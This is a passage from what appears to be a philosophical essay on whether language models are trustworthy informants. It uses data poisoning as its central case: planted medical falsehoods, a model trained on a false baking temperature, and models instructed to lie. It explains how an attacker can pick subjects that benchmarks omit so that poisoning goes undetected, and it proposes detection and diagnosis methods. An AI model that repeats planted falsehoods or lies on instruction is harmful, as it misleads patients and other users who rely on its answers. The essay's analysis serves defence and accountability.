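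If a model has learned 1,000 medical claims, ten of them false, a benchmark that tests 50 of the claims, chosen at random, has about a 60% chance of missing all ten falsehoods. If it includes one, the model loses one mark out of 50, which looks like ordinary error. An attacker who knows what the benchmark covers can make detection even less likely by choosing subjects it leaves out.

An honesty test won't catch a false claim about a drug that a model has absorbed, because the model can repeat it sincerely. Alber and colleagues proposed checking what models write against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Because this method checks individual claims instead of relying on an average benchmark score, it can catch falsehoods that no benchmark question covers. It can't catch falsehoods on subjects the database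 omits, and finding out whether the model learned a falsehood from planted text or made it up requires examining the training text.

### What users need from an informant

A patient who asks a model about a drug needs a true answer, and it is little help to learn that a false one was reasonable given the model's training. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig gives a general account of why people care about getting true answers from their sources. He asks what need the concept of knowledge meets, instead of trying to define knowledge by a list of conditions. People need true beliefs about their surroundings to act successfully, so they need to find others who can supply them. *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* (2004) quotes him as saying that the concept of knowledge "is used to flag approved sources of information".

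Vicki would be a terrible informant about her surroundings, however carefully she reasons. The deceived copy of a model would be a terrible informant too. Its user needs answers that are likely to be right about the subject they ask about, in the world where they live. For this purpose the reliabilist is right to emphasize accuracy, and a high average across all subjects doesn't make up for poor accuracy on that one.

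This doesn't refute internalism, because Craig's account is about knowledge, and internalists already agree that Vicki doesn't know there is a tree in front of her. They can accept that people should not rely on her and still hold that her belief is justified. But on Craig's account, it is a mistake to tell users that a model's beliefs are justified in the internalist's sense and expect them to take this as a reason to trust the model.

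Craig also distinguishes an informant, who tells people things, from a source of information, from which people can work things out. A model can be a poor informant but a useful source of information. Talkie is a poor informant about who governs Germany today, but a historian could learn from its answer what people believed in 1930. Researchers who know which claim they implanted can use the 450°F model to study how training works. But a home baker who asks that model for a recipe is treating it as an informant, and can't tell from its confident answer that this is a mistake.

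### What to repair, and who should answer for it

Accuracy tests can show that a model is wrong about a drug, but they don't identify the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the model is lying, developers have to change the instructions or training that made it willing to lie. If it reasons well but learned from bad text, they should correct the text. If it had good information and ignored it, correcting the text may remove this error but leave the model prone to others. If it believes documents plainly marked as false, the problem is how it learns, and deleting those documents won't solve it.

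To tell whether a model's errors come from its text or its training method, evaluators can train two copies, one on the original text and one on a corrected version, and give both the paired evidence test. If only the first copy makes the error, but both respond well to evidence, the text is the main problem. If both copies respond as readily to forgeries as to genuine corrections, the training method needs attention as well.

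Reliabilists also have a reason to care how well a model handles evidence, because this helps to predict whether it will stay accurate after release. An accuracy test measures how often a model is right under test conditions, but a released model will encounter new reports, forged web pages and users who are wrong. Two models with equal accuracy today may therefore deserve different amounts of trust, even from someone who thinks that only true answers matter.

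Finding the source of an error also helps to decide who is responsible for it. A manufacturer that instructs a model to recommend the wrong temperature bears much of the blame, along with any developer who knew the model would comply. Someone who plants medical misinformation online is to blame for doing so, but a developer who collects web text indiscriminately makes the attack easier. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who worked on the medical study, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data". A developer who knows this can't blame falsehoods in the training data entirely on bad luck.

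How much care developers should take is less clear. Anthropic describes its training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The company removes duplicates, filters the data with classifiers and says that it conducts due diligence. Removing duplicates can stop one false article from counting a thousand times, but it doesn't show whether the remaining copy is true. Nobody could check every sentence, but developers can reasonably check more closely where mistakes would be most harmful, as with drug doses, and record where text came from so that they can trace an error once someone finds it.

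The distinction between a justification and an excuse fits the developers of language models better than it fits the models themselves. If a demon wrote a model's corpus, the developers in his world would have the same documents as the developers in ours and could check them in the same ways. If both teams were careful, the deceived team would have a good excuse for releasing a model that is wrong about nearly everything. They would lose that excuse if they discovered the errors and left the model in use.
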